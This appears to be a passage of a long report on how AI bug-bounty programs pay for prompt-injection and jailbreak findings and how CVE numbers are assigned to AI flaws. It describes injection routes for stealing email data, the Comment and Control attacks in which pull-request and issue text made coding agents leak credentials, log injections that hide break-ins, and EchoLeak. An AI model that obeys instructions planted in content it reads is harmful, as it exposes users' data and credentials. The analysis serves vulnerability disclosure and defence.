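Joseph Thacker, the bounty hunter who regards most prompt injections as a means of delivery, offers a principle behind rules like these. Thacker imagines an assistant that reads a user's email and describes three ways in which a hidden instruction could steal private information:

- The assistant displays an image from the attacker's website, and the request for the image carries the information with it.
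- The assistant sends the information in an email.
- The assistant visits a web address that contains the information.

Nearly identical injections could exploit flaws that need different fixes. The developer can block images from unfamiliar sites, ask the user to approve outgoing email, or let the assistant visit only addresses the user has supplied. Each fix leaves the other two flaws open. Thacker therefore objects when managers close such reports as duplicates, and he advises hunters to name the actual bug in the title instead of writing "prompt injection".

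On this view, bounty programs should judge an injection by the harm it can make the assistant do, regardless of the skill needed to write it. A beginner's single sentence deserves acceptance if it can steal someone's email.

Thacker allows for exceptions, the other 5% of cases in the estimate. One is an AI system that reads security logs and decides when to raise an alarm. If an attacker can write text into the logs that makes it ignore a break-in, the developer has no image or outgoing email to block. A person could check every decision, but then the company would not need the AI system. The papers with hidden messages to AI reviewers are similar, because the harm is the reviewer's mistaken judgment.

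A critic could reply that Thacker's rule ignores the flaw common to all three email bugs, which is that the model follows instructions from strangers. The model will still do so after the developer fixes all three. If the developer later lets the assistant edit the user's calendar, attackers will have a new way to do harm, and a program that rejected earlier injection reports for lack of impact will have ignored a warning.

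The shared cause also affects more routes than any single repair can close. If an assistant reads from four sources (email, web pages, documents and calendar invitations) and can send information out in three ways, an attacker has 12 routes. Blocking one way out removes four of them, while making the model harder to fool makes all 12 less likely to work, including any the developer hasn't noticed.

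Models differed greatly in their vulnerability to prompt injection in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. A vendor that considers injection unavoidable might miss a chance to make its model much more resistant.

The critic's worry has a precedent in early reports of cross-site scripting. Many of them stemmed from a flaw in PHP, and fixing the applications one at a time left that flaw in place.

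Thacker could answer that PHP had a faulty line of code to correct, while no vendor can yet make a model ignore every malicious instruction. Blocking an outgoing email works however persuasive the injection is, so bounty programs have good reason to judge reports by their results. But the injection is still worth recording. A vendor could pay for the three email bugs separately and note that the same weakness made all of them possible, so that the people who train the model hear about it.

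### One flaw described in two ways

When a bounty program judges flaws by their impact, its decision depends heavily on how the finder words the report. Suppose OpenAI and Microsoft both have a browser assistant with the same flaw. When a visitor asks for a summary of a web page that contains one hidden sentence, the assistant sends part of the visitor's earlier conversation to the page's owner.

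An inexperienced finder tests this with one account, titles the report "Prompt injection in browser assistant", and includes a screenshot of the assistant obeying the hidden sentence. A more experienced finder creates a second test account to act as the victim, succeeds in seven of ten attempts, and titles the report "Web page can steal a visitor's private conversation".

| Report | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Microsoft's Copilot bounty |
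|---|---|---|
| "Prompt injection", shown on the finder's own account | Probably out, because it shows no leak or other harm | Out, because it shows no effect on another user |
| "Web page can steal a visitor's private conversation", 7 successes in 10 | In | In, if Microsoft rates it at least moderate |
| The same report with 3 successes in 10 | Probably out, because it falls short of 50% | Possibly in, because the flaw must be reproducible but the rules give no percentage |

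The attack uses the same single sentence in every row. The inexperienced finder's report fails because of how it describes the flaw and what it leaves out, although a careful triager at either company might see the danger and ask for more evidence.

Even the better report could fail by chance. If the attack's true success rate is 60% and a triager at OpenAI tries it ten times, there is about a 17% chance that it works fewer than five times. A finder who knows that the percentage matters can reduce that risk by recording more attempts.

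Bounty rules that ignore how easy an attack is can still put people who find easy attacks at a disadvantage. An office worker who notices a flaw by accident is less likely than a professional to set up a victim account, count how many attempts succeed, or know that "prompt injection" is a bad title for a report. If the program rejects the report because of weak evidence, the worker may think the attack itself didn't qualify. Microsoft would give the worker 30 days to request a single re-review and supply new information, such as a demonstration with a second account.

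## What simple AI exploits are paid

Bounty programs' published price lists usually base the payment for an accepted report on the damage the attack can do and the product it affects, regardless of how long the finder worked. A simple exploit can still earn less, because someone else may have reported an obvious flaw first and some programs pay extra for ideas they did not expect.

### How programs set a price

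Google sets a standard reward for each common type of flaw in each product tier, then adjusts it for the quality of the report and other factors. Its AI program also sets rewards by type of flaw and product tier. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward for an attack that changes a victim's account or data is $20,000 in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app, and $15,000 in a standard one, such as the coding assistant Jules. A researcher can therefore earn $5,000 less for the same attack in a standard product, however hard it was to find.

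TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise the top payment to $30,000. Suppose two people find different ways to delete a stranger's files from a flagship product. The one who uses a familiar trick and writes an ordinary report gets $20,000, while the one who uses a method new to Google and writes an excellent report gets $30,000, even though the victim would lose the same files. Part of the extra $10,000 is for the better report, but the rest is for originality, and an easy attack is less likely to be original.

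In its program for open-source software, Google may also pay more for flaws that are "unusually clever or severe". The bonus can therefore reward skill, but an unusually severe flaw can earn it even if finding it took no cleverness.

Google pays much more, however, when an attack is easy to carry out. For its most important mobile apps, Google offers up to $300,000 for a flaw that lets a remote attacker run code without the user doing anything. The limit falls to $150,000 if the user has to follow a link, $15,000 if the user has to install a malicious app, and $9,000 if the attacker has to be on the same network. A flaw that is hard to find but easy to use would earn a high reward under both sets of rules.

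When a flaw is easy to find, duplicate reports most directly reduce what each finder can expect to earn. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If ten people independently find an easy flaw worth $5,000, the first to report it gets $5,000 and the other nine get nothing, so the ten earn an average of $500. An expert who is the only person to find an equally severe but difficult flaw gets the full $5,000.

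A finder can also go unpaid because the vendor's own staff already know about the flaw. Under its 2023 criteria for AI flaws, Google doesn't reward reports of issues it already knows about. In May 2026 Anthropic warned researchers that it was working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. It said it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them.

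Prices can also change with the number of reports. In 2026 Google cut its rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser during a surge of AI-written reports. SecurityWeek reports that some rewards fell by 90% and that the base reward for a memory flaw is now $500, with more for flaws that attackers can easily reach and exploit. Hackers have traditionally admired memory flaws more than any other kind, so low regard for the work probably doesn't explain the cut.

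### What public price lists show

Piao and colleagues could compare prices at only 33 bounty programs. They had to leave out private programs and those that excluded AI flaws or paid no money.

| Price of AI flaws compared with conventional flaws | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 | 61% |
| Higher than for most flaws of comparable severity | 9 | 27% |
| Lower | 4 | 12% |

Many of the nine vendors that paid more classed their AI products as "core assets", but the top reward for an AI flaw was never higher than the top reward for a conventional one.

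Piao and colleagues conjecture that the four lower price lists pay less for AI flaws because the work is easier and the flaws are seen as having less impact. A vendor that pays less for all AI flaws also pays less for difficult work, such as finding a way to copy its model.

The 20 programs with equal prices could still pay less for easy attacks if their triagers underrated how severe those attacks are. Vendors are also still changing their prices. Piao and colleagues traced 205 changes to AI vendors' policies between 2018 and 2025, 36 of which concerned rewards, so some low prices may have been first guesses that the vendor later corrected.

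### Comment and Control

A case from April 2026, known as Comment and Control, shows what three vendors paid for closely related attacks, as opposed to what their price lists offer.

Many software teams use GitHub, a site owned by Microsoft, to store their code and discuss changes. An outsider can propose a change in a pull request or describe a problem in an issue. Some teams have AI agents that read these pull requests and issues automatically. The agents often have access to credentials, such as a key to a paid AI service or a token that lets them change the team's code.

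The security engineer Aonan Guan found that text in a pull request or issue could make an AI agent reveal its credentials. Guan first used this attack on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to attack Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

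The three attacks differed in complexity. The title of a pull request was enough to make Anthropic's agent post its credentials in a public comment. The attack on Google's agent used an issue and several comments. For Copilot, Guan had to get past three extra layers of protection that GitHub had added. The malicious issue also had to be assigned to Copilot by a member of the team, who would have seen only a harmless request because the rest of the text was hidden.

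In February 2026 criminals used the same approach against Cline, another coding tool. They planted instructions in an issue title, stole a credential from Cline's makers and published an unauthorised version that installed a second AI agent on about 4,000 developers' systems within eight hours, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*.

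All three vendors confirmed Guan's findings, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports, but they responded differently.

| Vendor | Assessment | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google | Accepted as valid | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
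| GitHub | Known architectural limitation | $500 | Told Guan it was exploring further restrictions |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* gives much of the timeline. Guan reported the first flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal more sensitive credentials, such as GitHub tokens, and it could. In November the company raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the $100.

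GitHub first closed Guan's report as informative. It called the problem a known issue without significant risk and said its staff could not reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, adding that the report had "sparked some great internal discussions".

Guan published the findings on 15 April. None of the three vendors had assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, so customers still using older versions might not have known they were at risk. Anthropic did assign a CVE number to a later prompt injection flaw in Claude Code, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026).

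Google credited five researchers with the Gemini finding, so an equal split of $1,337 would give each about $267.

### Why the payments were low

Anthropic's small payment is hard to explain as a judgment that the flaw was minor, because the company rated it critical and then raised the score. If the ease of the exploit reduced the payment, it did so after the rating. No vendor mentions ease in the replies that Guan quotes, and the vendors had several other possible reasons to pay little.

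GitHub's stated reason was that it already knew about the weakness. If its engineers had recorded the problem before Guan's report arrived, the report was close to a duplicate, and a harder attack on the same weakness might have earned no more. The explanation is less convincing because GitHub first said it couldn't reproduce the problem.

The $500 also doesn't match GitHub's usual payments. GitHub's *Rewards Structure*, apparently the scale it used before the fixed payments of July 2026, starts at $617 for a low-severity flaw. GitHub described the $500 as a thank-you, so it was probably not payment for a rated vulnerability. Any rating would have been debatable, because the scale gives access to another user's data in GitHub's automation service as an example of a critical flaw, worth at least $20,000, and certain credentials leaking into logs as an example of a low-severity one.

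Anthropic's $100 payment matches a rule in its later terms of 7 May 2026, which offer up to $100 for a report that leads the company to describe a security risk in its documentation. Under the same terms, flaws in its GitHub automation count as "non-core" unless they affect something more important. Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", so it may have thought that users mainly needed a clearer warning. But it also changed the code in response to the report, and the later rule doesn't show how it chose a payment six months earlier.

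Anthropic may not have promised Guan any money. Before it moved public reports to its bounty program in May 2026, Anthropic's disclosure policy mentioned no rewards and excluded problems with a model's prompts and responses. If Guan's report fell under that policy, even $100 was more than Anthropic had offered.

The attack on Anthropic's tool also depended on the project's setup. By default, GitHub withholds credentials when an outsider sends a pull request from a separate copy of the code, so the attack threatened only teams that had changed this setting or trusted the wrong person. That is a reason to pay less for the flaw, but also to give it a lower severity rating, which Anthropic did not do.

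The $1,337 Google paid for Guan's report is the lowest reward in its table for supply-chain flaws in standard open-source projects, so Google may have used that table. (A supply-chain flaw lets an attacker tamper with software that other people install or build on.) The match is weak evidence, though, because 1337 spells "leet", or elite, in hacker slang, and several of Google's other rewards use the same digits.

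### A better-paid attack on a similar tool

Anthropic paid far more for a related finding that RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, reported a few months later, in January 2026. The attack targeted Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action. It also began with instructions in a GitHub issue that made the agent leak credentials, but it relied on a faulty check of who was allowed to start the agent. Anthropic used the action on its own code, so an attacker could have altered the action and then reached every project that used it.

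Anthropic fixed the faulty check in four days. It rated the severity of RyotaK's findings at 7.8 and paid $3,800, plus a $1,000 bonus for further bypasses, according to GMO Flatt Security. RyotaK earned 48 times as much as Guan, although RyotaK's findings had a lower severity score.

| | Guan | RyotaK |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score from Anthropic | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Payment | $100 | $4,800 |
| Method | Prompt injection | Prompt injection and a faulty permission check |
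| Anthropic's own code at risk | Not shown | Yes |
| Main repair | One blocked command and a warning | A corrected permission check |

Anthropic has paid well for an attack that includes prompt injection, but the comparison doesn't show why Guan got so little. RyotaK's bounty could have been higher because the attack took more skill, exposed a specific mistake that Anthropic could correct, involved several vulnerabilities or threatened many more projects. The two severity scores may not be comparable, since RyotaK's came from CVSS 4.0 and Guan's may have come from an earlier version.

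RyotaK was also dissatisfied with the incentives, calling supply-chain security a "relatively under-incentivized area for researchers". People who find simple flaws are therefore not the only ones who complain about low bounties.

### Larger payments for plain-language attacks

Some programs offer large sums for jailbreaks, even though a jailbreak may consist entirely of ordinary sentences. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 it offered up to $25,000, 250 times Guan's bounty, for universal jailbreaks that got past an updated set of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI has run private campaigns on biological threats for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

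Anthropic had a good reason to ask for universal jailbreaks. Its head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, told Axios in 2024 that people broadly recognised that all deployed models could be jailbroken to some extent. Anthropic would have learned little from one more jailbreak that worked for a single request, but a universal jailbreak for an unreleased defence would have revealed a serious weakness before the public could exploit it.

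These offers show that a vendor will pay well for an attack written in plain language, but such an attack isn't necessarily easy to find. FAR.AI estimated in 2026 that finding a first universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 would cost more than $14,200, even with a ready-made toolkit. At that cost, a $25,000 prize would leave less than $10,800 in profit, although the earlier bounties were for other models and may have been easier to win. The sums offered are maximums, so they don't show what a typical winner received.

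Google's figures are more useful because they record what it paid. In 2025 it held four live hacking events for invited researchers, and its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives the number of reports and the total rewards for each. The averages below are rewards per report.

| Event | Subject | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, April | AI | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
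| Sunnyvale, June | Cloud services | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August | Not specified | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
| Mexico City, October | AI, Android, cloud and others | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

The AI event paid slightly more per report than two of the others and less than half as much as the cloud event. Google doesn't appear to pay less for AI flaws in general, and the cloud researchers may have found more serious flaws. The averages include any reports that earned nothing, and Google doesn't break them down by difficulty.

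People without an invitation may have earned much less. In October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws to date. If that total included the rewards from Tokyo, everyone else had earned roughly $30,000 since Google began accepting reports of AI flaws in 2023. This estimate is rough because Google may have counted the two figures differently. By comparison, Google paid over 700 researchers more than $17 million for flaws of all kinds in 2025.

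Most ordinary users who find a flaw in a chatbot probably find a jailbreak, which Google's bounty program excludes. A small total paid to the public would therefore not mean Google underpaid them.

### What a fair test of underpayment needs

A fair test of whether bounty programs pay less for easy flaws would compare easy and difficult flaws of the same severity in equally valuable products, and would separate duplicates from first reports. Suppose a program receives 100 easy reports and 100 difficult ones, and pays an average of $1,000 for the easy reports and $3,000 for the difficult ones. If 60 of the easy reports were duplicates that earned nothing, the other 40 earned an average of $2,500. If none of the difficult reports were duplicates, the gap between first reports is $500, not $2,000. The remaining $500 could be explained by the easy flaws being in less valuable products.

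The severity ratings also need checking, because they may be biased against easy attacks. Independent experts would have to rate the damage again without knowing how long the finder worked or what the program paid.

A program that pays more for new methods will tend to pay less for easy attacks, because many of them are familiar. Comparing payouts only among equally novel reports misses this effect, but comparing them without regard to novelty counts a deliberate reward for new knowledge as a penalty for ease. It is therefore sensible to report both comparisons.

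The sample would also have to be fairly large. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of reports in each group, $\sigma$ is how much payments vary between otherwise similar reports, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. Payments vary by multiples, so it makes sense to measure both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose payments typically vary by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction, so that $\sigma = 0.8$, and ease lowers them by 20%, so that $\delta = \ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$. The test would then need about 206 easy reports and 206 difficult ones. Google's four events produced fewer reports than that in total, and they covered many different products.

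None of the available evidence matches individual payments with severity ratings across a large number of reports. Piao and colleagues provide price lists but no individual payments, and Google's review gives payments but no severity ratings. The reports by Guan and RyotaK include both, but there are only two of them.

Bounty platforms such as HackerOne are better placed to study what simple AI exploits are paid, because they handle reports for many vendors and can see each report's severity rating, payment and whether it was a duplicate. The number of duplicates would give a rough measure of how easy each flaw was to find. A platform could share old reports with independent researchers, with the vendors' permission and after the vendors had fixed the flaws. But requiring a fix would exclude many prompt injections, which vendors often can't fix completely.

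## When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

Guan earned three bounties for Comment and Control, but none of the vendors gave the flaws a CVE number, which would have warned people who use the products. The rules for assigning these numbers contain nothing about how much skill an attack takes, but they leave a lot to the judgment of the organisation that applies them, which is often the vendor.

### How a CNA reaches a decision

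The CVE Program's current rules took effect on 25 August 2026. They separate requirements, marked "must", from recommendations, marked "should". Most of the rules that affect AI flaws are recommendations, so a CNA can depart from one without breaking the rules. A CNA that seriously or repeatedly fails to follow the rules can lose its status.

A CNA first decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability (rule 4.1), meaning that it can harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or breach a security policy. The policy can be implicit, so if a dental clinic's email assistant leaks the patient list, the leak counts even without a written promise to keep the list private.

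Under the CVE Program's rule 4.1.2, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The program's examples of impact are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and other violations of security policy.

Rule 4.1.6 covers defences that everyone knows are imperfect. Nobody expects a spam filter to stop every unwanted message, so a message that gets through doesn't reveal a vulnerability in the filter. The CVE Program's examples of exceptions are a defence that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific vulnerability in a defence's implementation, such as a spam filter that stops checking mail after midnight. The program clarified the rule's wording in 2026. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a chatbot's safety filter, like a spam filter, is known to be imperfect.

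The vendor often gets the first chance to assign the number, but this "right of first refusal" (rule 4.2.1) is not a veto. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the case goes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign a number within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. A silent vendor can therefore delay the number by about six days, if the Root is told as soon as the vendor's deadline passes.

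The finder of an unpublished flaw has a harder time. If the vendor decides no vulnerability exists, the finder has to go through a formal dispute. If the vendor acknowledges the vulnerability but won't assign it a number, the finder can ask for one from a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that other CNAs don't.

A rule added in 2026 helps finders who report through bounty programs. It requires a CNA to offer some way to request a CVE number without accepting terms that would restrict its assignment or publication. A vendor that takes requests only from people who sign a confidentiality agreement could lose its right of first refusal.

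A CNA should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and the flaw is, or will become, public. It should also disclose the flaw publicly if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if people other than the vendor need to act or assess their own risk (rule 4.2.2.2). The CNA should assign a number even if no fix exists, whereas bounty programs commonly exclude flaws that a vendor can't fix.

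Under one of the mandatory rules, a CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as AI or cloud computing (rule 4.2.3). A vendor can still refuse to number a flaw in an AI product on the grounds that the flaw has no security impact. If a CNA still can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign the number (rule 4.4.3), so that people can refer to the problem.

Regardless of the attacker's skill, the rules also exclude some attacks that almost anyone could carry out, such as stealing a computer or flooding a website with traffic.

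### The rules applied to four AI flaws

| Flaw | Security impact | Do other people need to act? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in the attacker's own chat | Usually none | Usually not | No number |
| Indirect injection that leaks data from a hosted assistant | Loss of confidentiality | Perhaps, to assess past leaks | A number, if the flaw becomes public |
| The same injection in an installed coding agent | Loss of confidentiality | Yes, to install an update | A number |
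| Disclosure of an application's hidden instructions | Depends on what they contain and whether they are meant to be secret | Depends on the product | Could go either way |

A jailbreak in the attacker's own chat usually gives no access to anyone else's data. The vendor can also argue that its safeguards are inherently imperfect. The finder might reply that the exception for ineffective defences applies because the safeguards are so weak.

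Suppose a filter blocks 99 of 100 harmful requests, but one universal jailbreak gets all 100 through. CNAs might disagree about whether the filter is fundamentally ineffective or a good filter with one weakness, and the CVE Program sets no threshold for deciding. An easy jailbreak would help the finder's argument, since a filter that beginners can defeat in a minute is harder to call effective than one that resisted experts for months. But the finder would still have to show a security impact.

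The indirect injection is a stronger candidate for a CVE number. If one sentence in an email makes a hosted assistant send out a clinic's patient list, the loss of confidentiality is clear. The vendor can fix its own servers without the clinic's help, but the clinic may have to find out whether anyone has already taken the list and decide whether to tell its patients. Because someone other than the vendor may need to assess the risk, there is a reason to publish the flaw and give it a number.

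A vendor has the most discretion when nobody else knows about the flaw. The CVE Program forbids CNAs to assign numbers to flaws they don't intend to publish, unless the flaw is already public or somebody else will publish it. So a vendor that quietly fixes the assistant and decides the harm was minor may never assign a number. If the finder publishes the flaw, a Root can reconsider the vendor's decision.

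The case for a CVE number is clearer when the same injection affects an installed coding agent. The vendor can release a repaired version, but the old one stays on developers' computers until they replace it, so they need to know which versions are unsafe.

Whether disclosure of hidden instructions counts as a vulnerability depends more on the product. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, so extracting one doesn't violate any secrecy policy. Another company might put an internal password in its instructions, and extracting them would then give an attacker access. Most cases probably fall between these extremes, and two careful CNAs could disagree about them.

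The CVE Program's counting rules also bear on Thacker's complaint that managers close different injection bugs as duplicates. CNAs should give separate numbers to flaws that a developer can fix independently. Thacker's email assistant, which could leak data in three ways, would therefore get three numbers.

Another rule helps a CNA decide whether to give a CVE number to the model or to each application built on it. If a component can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number; otherwise, the component gets a single number that covers them all. A developer can use an easily fooled model fairly safely by not letting it send anything out, which favours numbering each application. Somebody who believes no use of the model is safe would favour one number for the model.

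### What the records contain

CNAs have numbered attacks on several well-known AI products, both hosted and installed.

| CVE number | Product | Affected versions | CNA | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | None listed (hosted) | Microsoft | 9.3 |
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio | 17.14.0 to before 17.14.12 | Microsoft | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-54316 | Claude Code | 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 | GitHub | 6.0 (CVSS 4.0) |
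| CVE-2026-12537 | Gemini CLI | Before 0.39.1 | Google Cloud | 7.8, or 10.0 in CVSS 4.0 |
| CVE-2026-126767 | OpsTree REMS | Up to 1.0.0 | VulnCheck | 4.3, or 5.3 in CVSS 4.0 |

The first, widely known as EchoLeak, was an indirect injection that let an outsider extract information from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user doing anything. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), the vulnerability database GCVE's copy of the record, includes a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number anyway and scored it 9.3. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, the same as the clinic's leak, because it counted neither damage beyond the affected system nor loss of integrity.

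Other flaws in hosted products have also received CVE numbers. In October 2025 Microsoft assigned one to a flaw in Copilot for Word, which GCVE lists under the same title and tag as EchoLeak. The security company Intruder lists another Copilot record with that tag, for a flaw that let an attacker tamper with information.

A flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio let an attacker run code on a developer's computer. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) classifies it as command injection and links to an article that explains how to exploit the flaw through prompt injection. Developers can tell from the listed version numbers whether to update.

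The flaw recorded for Claude Code was in its list of trusted websites. According to OSV's *Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had approved all of huggingface.co, where anyone can share AI models, so the agent could open attacker-controlled pages there without further approval. An attacker who influenced the agent could use those pages to extract data. The CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) classifies the flaw as an overly permissive list and exposure of information. Thacker would probably approve, because the record identifies a mistake in the application that the developer can correct.

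The Gemini CLI flaw is in an AI product but is closer to a conventional software bug. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a malicious settings file that could run commands on the host computer before the tool's sandbox started. The attack didn't require manipulating a model. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) accordingly classifies the flaw as improper input validation.

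OpsTree REMS, a software-monitoring tool, has the least harmful flaw of the five. A logged-in user could make its chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions. According to the record in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, those instructions could help an attacker write further injections. The record doesn't mention passwords or customer data.

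Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes this kind of disclosure, so the finding would have earned nothing there, but it got a CVE number in another company's product. The choice of CNA may explain why. VulnCheck, which assigned the number, sells information about vulnerabilities and had no stake in OpsTree's reputation. It has published about 46 records a day over the past six months, so it presumably can't spend long on each one.

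Third parties assign many of these numbers. Of the ten newest records on CIRCL's page, VulnCheck assigned four, the vulnerability database VulDB assigned one, and GitHub assigned one. Vendors assigned the other four for their own products. So a vendor that considers prompt injection unimportant can't keep all such flaws out of the catalogue, although it has more influence over flaws in products that only it can examine.

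Some recorded attacks are very simple. CIRCL lists one in Windsurf, a coding tool, in which an attacker only had to put instructions in a filename. Another record covers nnU-Net, a medical imaging project that used a Claude agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. Any logged-in GitHub user could hijack the agent by opening an issue, according to vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The attack closely resembles Comment and Control, but this one has a CVE number and a severity score of 7.2.

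Eight of the ten newest records on CIRCL's page list the attack's complexity as low. One lists it as high, and the other has a different rating in each version of CVSS. This is good evidence that an attack doesn't have to be complicated to get a CVE number. But the records can't show how often CNAs reject requests for easy attacks, because CIRCL lists only successful requests.

### Counting prompt injection records

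CVE records usually classify the weakness involved using a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists prompt injection as CWE-1427. Counting the CVE records that cite this category gives a rough but unreliable estimate of the number of prompt injection flaws.

MITRE released CWE-1427 on 19 November 2024, according to CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024), so CNAs could not use it when they first published earlier flaws. A list called *CWE-1427*, whose newest entry dates from 31 March 2026, has seven records, while CIRCL had 29 by mid-November.

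| Publication date | Records citing CWE-1427 |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 6 |
| 1 January to 31 March 2026 | 1 |
| 1 April to mid-November 2026 | About 22 |

The last figure comes from subtracting the seven earlier records from CIRCL's total, so it would be too high if somebody had since added the category to an older record. It also depends on the database, as vuln.today counted only 17 records in November. GCVE links 28,615 records to SQL injection, roughly a thousand times as many as CIRCL links to prompt injection. SQL injection had a head start of more than two decades, so the ratio doesn't measure how seriously CNAs take each type of attack.

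The count misses some of the best-known AI flaws. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a general category for injection and the GitHub Copilot flaw under command injection, the parent category of CWE-1427. The Claude Code and Gemini CLI records don't cite CWE-1427 either. The guidance for CWE-1427 encourages some of these omissions by warning that indirect injections and jailbreaks may have a different root cause and so belong in another category. A CNA that follows the guidance carefully will leave out some attacks that most people would call prompt injections.

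The count also includes flaws that have little to do with prompts. Johnson Controls used CWE-1427 for a flaw in an installer for building equipment, but probably chose the wrong category. The rest of the record describes search-order hijacking, in which a program loads an attacker's file instead of the correct one. Another record, for an editor called Lavish, mainly concerns a local server that didn't check who was sending it requests. An attacker could use it to put text into an AI agent's queue, but could also read files directly.

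The increase in 2026 therefore has several possible explanations. Researchers may have found more flaws, developers released many more agents, and CNAs may have become more familiar with the category. A better count would start with every record for an AI product and have people read the descriptions instead of relying on the category each CNA chose. It would still omit flaws that never got a CVE number.

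### The CVE Program's AI forum

On 30 July 2026 the CVE Program held an online forum about AI, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The forum covered the large number of vulnerabilities that people now find with AI, most of them in ordinary software. The forum notes (CVE Program, 2026) list no session on flaws in AI products.

Such flaws came up only in written survey comments, where some participants mentioned prompt attacks, data leaks, immature AI libraries and the difficulty of managing the accounts that AI agents use. The notes contain no count of the people who raised these problems and no proposed rule for assigning them CVE numbers. The omission is weak evidence of indifference, since the organisers had chosen a different subject.

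The forum is more informative about the people who process requests. Nearly half of the survey participants received and checked reports, and 44% assigned or published CVEs. Participants described backlogs, burnout and delays in getting CVE numbers. They complained that AI lets less-skilled reporters submit polished but weak findings, including ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities and reports with no demonstrated security impact.

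These complaints are about bad reports, not easy flaws. Still, many bad reports could make reviewers suspicious of genuine ones, as happened with file inclusion reports in the 2000s. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that CNAs of last resort may have to decide with incomplete technical information, and that overloaded vendors may be slow to help them. Both problems weaken the main safeguard against a vendor's mistaken refusal.

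The CVE Program has also designed a six-month pilot for leading AI companies, described in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. It would let them assign CVE numbers to flaws that their AI systems discover in other suppliers' software, provided the supplier doesn't already have a CNA. Any publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets the program's criteria should get a number, however low its severity. The pilot wouldn't change how the same companies handle prompt injections in their own assistants.

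### Hosted products and the case against numbers

Vendors have a reasonable argument for not assigning a CVE number to every flaw in a hosted service. The vendor runs the only copy, so once it fixes a flaw, every customer has the fix. If 20,000 companies each spent 15 minutes reading a notice about a flaw the vendor had already fixed, that would take 5,000 hours and make no one safer.

The tag for hosted services reduces this burden, because a company that only wants to know what to update can filter out the tagged records. The vendor's argument also holds only if a repair ends the customer's problem, which it doesn't always do.

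In a dispute from August 2025, Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without making the usual entry in the audit log, which organisations use to see who has opened what. A user could cause this with a simple request. Microsoft fixed the flaw but did not assign a CVE number. It told Korman that it assigns numbers when customers need to act to protect themselves, and that here they did not. It had also rated the flaw as important, one level below critical, the rating at which it numbers flaws in cloud services even if customers have nothing to do.

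Customers had nothing to install, as Microsoft said, but the repair made only future logs complete. Suppose a hospital had searched its June logs to learn whether a departing employee had looked at patient files, and found nothing. Those logs would still have gaps after the repair, and unless somebody told the hospital about the flaw, it would have no reason to doubt its conclusion.

The hospital needed to assess its risk, which under rule 4.2.2.2 is a reason to publish a flaw and assign it a CVE number. The CVE Program lists no change to that rule since the version in force in August 2025. The rule is a recommendation, so Microsoft could decline without breaking a mandatory one. Microsoft cited severity and what customers had to do, and did not mention how easy the request was. The case is therefore better evidence of a disagreement about hosted services than of contempt for simple attacks.

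### Who is worse off without a number

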